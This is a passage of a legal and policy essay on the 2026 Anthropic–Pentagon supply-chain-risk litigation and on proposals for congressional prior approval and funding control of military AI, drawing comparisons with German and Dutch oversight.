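- The government had punished it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It had received no fair chance to respond beforehand, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- Hegseth's actions had broken section 3252 and the general law on agency decisions.
- Other agencies had cut it off without legal authority.
- Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products.

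On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a claimant who is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. She found that the measures were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company had been entitled to notice, and that section 3252 was meant for saboteurs. The order blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon still did not have to use Claude and could lawfully change suppliers.

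The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not seek an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic won on almost everything. On speech, Lin cited Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance" and a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin replied that the Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for two years without treating them as a security risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei that the two sides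 were "very close" to a deal.

Lin found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent did not include that explanation. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. No committee had asked for the missing explanation, so a duty that Congress had created for its own benefit was enforced only because a company sued.

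Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. It relied on *Youngstown* but mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing, and Judge Lin found that this did not establish that he lacked authority. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out his order, because it was retaliatory and denied the company due process. She did not decide how far a president may go in telling agencies which AI to buy.

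### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed that harm against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets AI during a war, a phrase quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

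On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reasoning differed from Lin's on nearly every point, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explained.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
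| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final words of the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth did not properly consider them | A "clean break" was reasonable |
| Notice before exclusion | Required, because nothing was urgent | Not required, because the need was urgent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

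The different wording of the two statutes explains much of the split. Katsas agreed that section 3252 suggests hostile intent and that Lin could reasonably find none. But he thought that training Claude to refuse some tasks was enough under the 2018 Act. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quoted his concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

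Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic's limits on Pentagon users existed only in the contract and that the company could not enforce them through the software. Both courts are partly right, because Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon has installed but decides during training what the next model will refuse. The Pentagon, though, tests each version and can decline to install it.

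The statutes do not explain the disagreement about motive as easily. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because it tied the designation to a contract term. The government's wider measures support Lin's, because a dispute over Pentagon contracts does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit had to judge only the narrower exclusion from defence work.

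Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and that Congress had not meant to cover a supplier that openly restricts its product. The National Law Review noted that, under the majority's reading, a developer that can push updates to its app might count as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection could count as one too.

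Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month.

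The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin's temporary order in California became a permanent injunction. The ban across all agencies therefore remains blocked.

### What the Anthropic rulings leave undecided

The two courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that says no. Neither decided whether the military may lawfully use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, or to select and attack targets with no human involved. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could buy another company's model for either purpose. Anyone that model harmed would have to sue separately and would face the same barriers as the driver's son.

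Anthropic avoided most of those barriers. It knew what the government had done to it, it could point to statutes with definitions and required steps, and the government put the whole record on the public docket. A future administration might disclose less. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit disclosure of a designation and, when the Pentagon does so, bars federal courts from reviewing actions taken "under such authority". Lawfare argued that this wording may protect only the decision to limit disclosure, and that Anthropic had other ways to get into court regardless. No court has had to decide the question in Anthropic's dispute.

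### Are judges competent to decide?

The case for judicial restraint is that judges see a few documents months after the event, have no intelligence staff and do not answer to voters, and that a mistaken order could lead to deaths. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, and that she and Judge Katsas suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify excluding the company.

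A group of 149 former judges told the same court that ordinary review has no "national security" exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed their brief. Much of what Lin did supports their argument. She read a definition, checked which official had written the risk assessment, and checked whether six letters contained a discussion that Congress had required. Judges do similar work in disputes about pollution permits, and the D.C. Circuit majority did it when it decided what "manipulate" means.

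Some legal questions depend on military judgment. To decide whether a less drastic measure than excluding Claude was "reasonably available", a court has to assess how quickly the Pentagon, while fighting Iran, could check every system that used Claude. Judges have good reason to defer to the military on that question.

Courts have less reason to defer on how a product works, because both sides can produce evidence. On 17 March Michael declared under oath that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim, and the government eventually conceded that the company did not have the access to do so. If Lin had accepted the first declaration, a factual mistake would have helped to justify the designation.

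## Requiring approval or funds before an AI system is used

Courts rule on a use of AI after the government has decided on it, and often after it has harmed somebody. Congress could act earlier by requiring the president to get its approval before the government uses certain systems. Congress already has a similar power over government spending.

### Notice, objection and approval

Under a notice rule, the president tells Congress about an AI system and can use it whether or not anyone replies. A right to object adds a waiting period, during which Congress can pass a law to stop him. Under a prior approval rule, using the system is illegal until Congress passes a law allowing it. Congress does not act on most things, so the outcome often depends on whether the rule lets the president use the system when Congress does nothing.

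Suppose the president wants to use an autonomous drone swarm, and every member of Congress votes.

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | He uses it | 290 representatives and 67 senators, to pass a ban over his veto |
| Right to object | He uses it after the waiting period | The same |
| Prior approval | It stays illegal | One chamber that votes no or never votes |

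Under the first two rules, the president can keep the swarm if 146 representatives or 34 senators support him, enough to sustain a veto. Under a prior-approval rule, he needs a majority in both chambers. In June 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 48 to direct Trump to end hostilities with Iran, but he continued them. If a prior-approval rule had applied to an AI system and the same 50 senators had voted against approving it, he could not lawfully have used it.

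Arms sales show how little a right to object can achieve. Congress has been able to object to large foreign arms sales since the 1970s, but it has never blocked one with a resolution of disapproval. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The right still has some effect, because presidents have sometimes delayed or changed a sale after members complained informally.

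Prior approval has its own weaknesses. The War Powers Resolution formally sets a similar rule, under which an operation must end after 60 days unless Congress authorizes it. Presidents have avoided this limit by denying that an operation amounted to "hostilities", and they could avoid a ban on unapproved AI by disputing its definitions. Congress would also have to enact the ban, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, though only once.

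### O'Keefe's scheme

Cullen O'Keefe compares his proposal for prior approval to Senate confirmation of senior officials. The Senate votes on the heads of departments but not on every employee, because one employee can do only limited harm. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, O'Keefe argues, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. He also thinks Congress cannot write rules in advance for every choice engineers make, but can judge a particular system once it exists.

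The scheme would work as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", functions in which AI could seriously threaten the constitutional order and a remedy afterwards would do little good. O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and military deployments inside the United States.
2. A statute bans AI in those functions unless Congress has expressly authorized it.
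3. The statute exempts systems that pose little of this risk, such as narrow AI. It also lets agencies develop and test prototypes, with a generous budget.
4. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for one system, covering its models, safeguards, test results, operators and purposes.
5. After negotiations, Congress votes on an ordinary bill that authorizes that deployment. The bill can set an expiry date, require reports, or cancel the approval if the agency breaks a condition.
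6. The bill permits some modifications, such as security fixes, and prohibits others, such as adapting the software for a riskier use.
7. Officials who wilfully use a system without approval face civil and criminal penalties, as do companies that wilfully help them.

A new Congressional AI Research Office would study the proposals. Each party would have its own experts there, and the parties would share some staff. Members could try out prototypes on secure computers.

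The uses O'Keefe suggests are all domestic, though he says the list is incomplete. The scheme would cover an NSA system that built profiles of Americans from purchased data, but it would cover Maven's use against Iran only if Congress added targeting to the list.

The ban would depend on courts and prosecutors to enforce it. O'Keefe models it on the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which bars the use of the army for domestic law enforcement without express authorization. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the administration had broken that law in Los Angeles, but the ruling came nearly three months after the troops arrived, and an appeals court put it on hold. The criminal penalties O'Keefe proposes would depend on prosecutors who work for the president. He compares them to those in the Antideficiency Act, which makes it a crime to wilfully spend more than Congress has appropriated,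 but nobody is known to have been convicted under that act. The penalties might deter companies more than officials, since a company has to consider what the next administration's prosecutors will do.

### Gillibrand's approval vote for autonomous weapons

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require a vote of this kind for fully autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. Senate text, the Pentagon could not develop, buy, field or use them, with a few exceptions. The main one is for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft against incoming weapons. For anything else, the secretary of defense could ask Congress for permission on these terms:

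- He sends the Armed Services Committees a request with a classified annex. It explains why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job, limits the places, times and types of target, and describes safeguards against unintended escalation. The Pentagon's general counsel certifies that the intended use complies with the law of war.
- A member introduces a joint resolution of approval within 30 days. If the committee has not acted on it 20 days later, it goes to the full chamber anyway.
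- The Senate can debate the resolution for at most ten hours and cannot amend it.
- If the resolution becomes law, the Pentagon can field the weapon for three years. To renew the approval, the secretary must certify that the weapon stayed within its limits.

When Gillibrand announced the bill in June, no other lawmakers had signed on to it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). She planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA. The Senate Armed Services Committee based its own AI framework on a different bill and does not appear to have adopted the approval vote.

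In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, says he prefers a vote to the waivers common in national security laws, which depend only on the president's own determinations and reports. The anthropologist Roberto González objects in the same article that an under secretary such as Emil Michael could still approve other risky uses, including support for lethal targeting. He is right that the requirement is narrow, since targeting software such as Maven would not need a vote.

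The ban on development could also defeat the purpose of the vote. Unlike O'Keefe's scheme, the bill has no general exemption for prototypes, so the Pentagon might be unable to build and test the swarm it wanted Congress to approve. The documents that the secretary must send with his request do not include test results.

### Gridlock and emergencies

O'Keefe accepts that gridlock may be the most compelling objection to his scheme. He replies that automating the executive without much stronger oversight would be disastrous, and that Congress already makes detailed decisions about buying weapons. These are good reasons to ask Congress, but they don't show that it would decide in time. When the 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October, Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Delay can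 also lead to deaths, for example if the system would have warned pilots about civilians near a target.

A simple majority of senators could pass Gillibrand's resolution, and they could force a vote within about 50 days of the request. O'Keefe's approvals would be ordinary bills, which usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Congress could create a fast track for them too, but a fast track limits debate and amendments, so Congress would lose some of the negotiation he wants. Gillibrand's fast track gives senators a way to force a vote but gives House members no equivalent, so House leaders could leave the resolution off the schedule.

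If approval followed ordinary Senate procedure, a single senator could also delay a cyber defence tool over an unrelated issue. In 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville delayed more than 400 military promotions for months because he opposed the Pentagon's abortion policy.

Neither scheme clearly provides for an emergency. Suppose an enemy learns to jam the links between US drones and their operators, so that only drones that choose their own targets still work. Gillibrand's approval procedure has no emergency clause, so the Pentagon would have to wait for the vote before attacking with those drones. Her exceptions do cover the defence of ships and bases, where a delay of seconds matters most.

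### Secret systems and changing models

Gillibrand's bill prescribes wording for the approval resolution that identifies the weapon only as the one described in the secretary's request of a given date, but another clause requires the resolution to name the system and its missions. Congress would have to fix that conflict. If the details stayed in a classified annex, the public would learn little more than that Congress had approved an autonomous weapon.

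The bill sends the request to two committees, but all 535 members would vote on it. For AI systems whose existence is secret, Congress could use a classified schedule, as it does for intelligence spending. Members would still need to read and understand the schedule, and the cleared staff of O'Keefe's research office could help them.

Model updates are a problem for both schemes. O'Keefe would let Congress permit changes that maintain a system's core functions, but a new model could do the same job and make different mistakes. Gillibrand's rules for the vote do not mention updates. For weapons under her exceptions, the Pentagon must tell Congress about substantial changes to the algorithms, so the omission may be unintentional. Congress could avoid repeated votes by approving a system along with any later version that passes the same tests.

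### The commander-in-chief objection

Both schemes would operate through laws that the president can sign or veto, which avoids the problem the Supreme Court found in *INS v. Chadha*. A president would object to the content of the laws instead. As with other limits on military AI, his case would be weak against a rule on buying a weapon and stronger against a rule on which missions it could be used for. Gillibrand's bill would impose both kinds of rule. The Pentagon would propose the limits itself, which helps Congress's case, but the president could reply that he had no other way to get the weapon.

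The domestic uses O'Keefe discusses raise a different constitutional claim. In *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court described decisions about investigating and prosecuting crimes as belonging exclusively to the executive. A president could argue that this authority includes choosing which tools to use. Congress can answer that it has long regulated investigators' tools, including wiretaps since 1968. Choosing software also differs from choosing whom to prosecute, although the distinction is less clear when the software recommends defendants.

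### Germany's consent to armed deployments

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, for armed deployments abroad, normally in advance. A 2005 law requires the government's request to state the mission, area, duration, cost and legal basis, along with the maximum number of soldiers and their capabilities. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it. Most mandates last about a year, so a mission ends unless the Bundestag renews the mandate.

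The law makes exceptions for urgency and gridlock. In an emergency, the government can send soldiers first, but it must ask for consent without delay and withdraw them if the Bundestag refuses. Minor missions count as approved unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members ask for a debate within seven days. A mission can still end before the Bundestag is able to vote, as happened in 2011 when German forces flew civilians out of Libya. The court decided in 2015 that the government then had to inform the Bundestag but did not need its consent. An autonomous cyberattack could finish much faster than that evacuation, so it too could be over before a vote.

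The Bundestag has never refused a request. In a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority, and it is unlikely to propose a mission it expects parliament to reject. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the vote on joining the US-led campaign against al-Qaeda to his remaining in office, and won by only 336 votes to 326. The German record shows that an army can operate under a requirement for prior approval, but it is weaker evidence of how the requirement would work when the president's opponents control the legislature, as they will control Congress from January 2027.

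Deeks cites a theory, described by the law professor Tom Ginsburg, that democracies tend to win their wars because leaders need evidence to justify a war to the legislature, and because a public vote to fight shows the enemy that the country is committed. A closed vote on an AI system could still make officials present evidence, but it would not show an enemy that the country is committed.

The German rule covers missions in which soldiers take part in armed operations. It would probably apply to pilots flying attack drones from a safe distance, whom the US executive's reading of "hostilities" might leave out. But the rule does not cover the software soldiers use on a mission, so the Bundestag would not vote separately on whether the pilots could use AI to find targets.

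The German parliament's budget committee comes closer to controlling technology, because it normally votes on each military contract above €25 million. In 2018 Germany leased Israeli Heron TP drones without weapons. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition, declined to support arming the drones, and the committee did not approve missiles for them until April 2022.

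### The Dutch bodies that approve and inspect intelligence methods

In the Netherlands, a small legal commission, the TIB, gives prior approval for intrusive intelligence methods. Under a 2017 law, a minister must first authorize methods such as hacking, wiretapping and bulk interception. The TIB's three members, at least two of whom have experience as judges, then check whether the authorization is lawful. If they find it unlawful, it lapses. In urgent cases, the agencies can start before the review. A second body, the CTIVD, inspects how the agencies use their powers and can examine their files and systems.

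This arrangement covers AI more directly than the German one. The 2017 law regulates automated data analysis and bars the agencies from acting against a person solely because of the results of that analysis. In the flour-truck example, a Dutch analyst could not lawfully have relied on the model's score alone. But the TIB reviews the use of a method against particular targets and would not normally decide whether a new version of a model was accurate enough. Neither body approves targets in a war.

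Dutch lawmakers have since found that requiring approval in advance can be too rigid for fast-moving cyber investigations. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can supervise an operation as it runs and order the agencies to stop it. The agencies can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. This kind of supervision would suit AI models that change after approval. An American version would need members whom the president could not easily dismiss, which is a reason to give the job to judges, such as those on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

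### Money as the older form of approval

O'Keefe notes that early Congresses set the number of troops and their rations. Congress no longer goes into that much detail, but most military funds still expire, and agencies cannot replace them unless both chambers pass a new law.

In June 1973 President Nixon vetoed a bill that would have cut off money for bombing Cambodia, and the House failed to override him. But he needed new funds to keep the government running, and on 1 July he signed spending laws that ended the money for combat in Indochina after 15 August. Although his opponents never won the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, they could refuse to pass spending laws that did not include the cutoff.

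Withholding money works best against expensive programmes. The Pentagon cannot build a huge drone fleet without a large appropriation, but a new AI model costs it relatively little. Its 2025 contracts with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, about 0.02 per cent of a $1.1 trillion budget. It could pay for a new targeting model out of general funds for software or operations. To prevent that, Congress would have to write a condition into the spending law, such as a ban on using any of the money to deploy a targeting model until the committees have the model's test results.

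Congress attaches conditions to weapons programmes, but many only require information. For fiscal year 2026, appropriators complained that they could not properly assess spending on Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence programme. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds* reported that the appropriators provided about $13.4 billion anyway, while asking for a spending plan within 60 days and regular updates. Once the bill passed, the Pentagon would regain most of its leverage.

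### The 2027 requests for drones and AI computing

For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested its largest sums for military AI outside the yearly appropriations bills. It requested $1.1 trillion through those bills and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of the $350 billion under next-generation technology and autonomy. According to MeriTalk, the $102.5 billion included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI computing infrastructure.

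The Pentagon says reconciliation gives it more flexibility to make large, one-time investments. Reconciliation also weakens Congress's later control. Annual spending bills usually need some votes from the Senate minority, which can demand conditions in return. A reconciliation bill doesn't need those votes, and Senate rules make it hard to include provisions that have little to do with the budget, such as a requirement for human judgment in targeting.

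The money can also last for years. A 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon about $156 billion to use until September 2029. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. If the new Democratic majorities want to take back what is left, they will need to pass a law, which Trump can veto. Without one, the administration can keep using the money until the deadline.

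By early December 2026 Congress had granted neither the $53.6 billion for drones nor the $46 billion for computing. The Senate had not even taken the first formal step towards a reconciliation bill by mid-November, Legal 500 reported. The regular spending bills offered much less:

- The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's main drone office.
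- The Senate committee's draft, released in November, would add $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. It would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding. Munitions, missile defence, F-35 fighters and the drone group appear to account for about $59 billion of that, so most of the computing request must have been left out.

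Neither bill was law, and a stopgap measure was funding the government largely at the previous year's levels.

The delay constrained the Pentagon. In September the group's director said he did not know whether the money would come and warned that a lapse could kill the group's "momentum", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). Emil Michael said that without the reconciliation money the Pentagon would not be able to "buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

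But Congress was not withholding the money to get better AI safeguards, although it had a chance to do so. In May, Senator Joni Ernst asked Michael whether Directive 3000.09 was keeping pace with the drone group's growth, and he answered that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Congress could have released the drone money in stages as the Pentagon published and met new rules.

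The computing request could also affect whether suppliers can refuse. A Pentagon official described the project to DefenseScoop as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". The Pentagon uses OpenAI's models through the company's cloud service. If it instead ran a company's model on government computers, the company might no longer be able to see how officials used the model or enforce its limits on that use. Congress could fund the computers on the condition that they keep complete logs that inspectors general can read.
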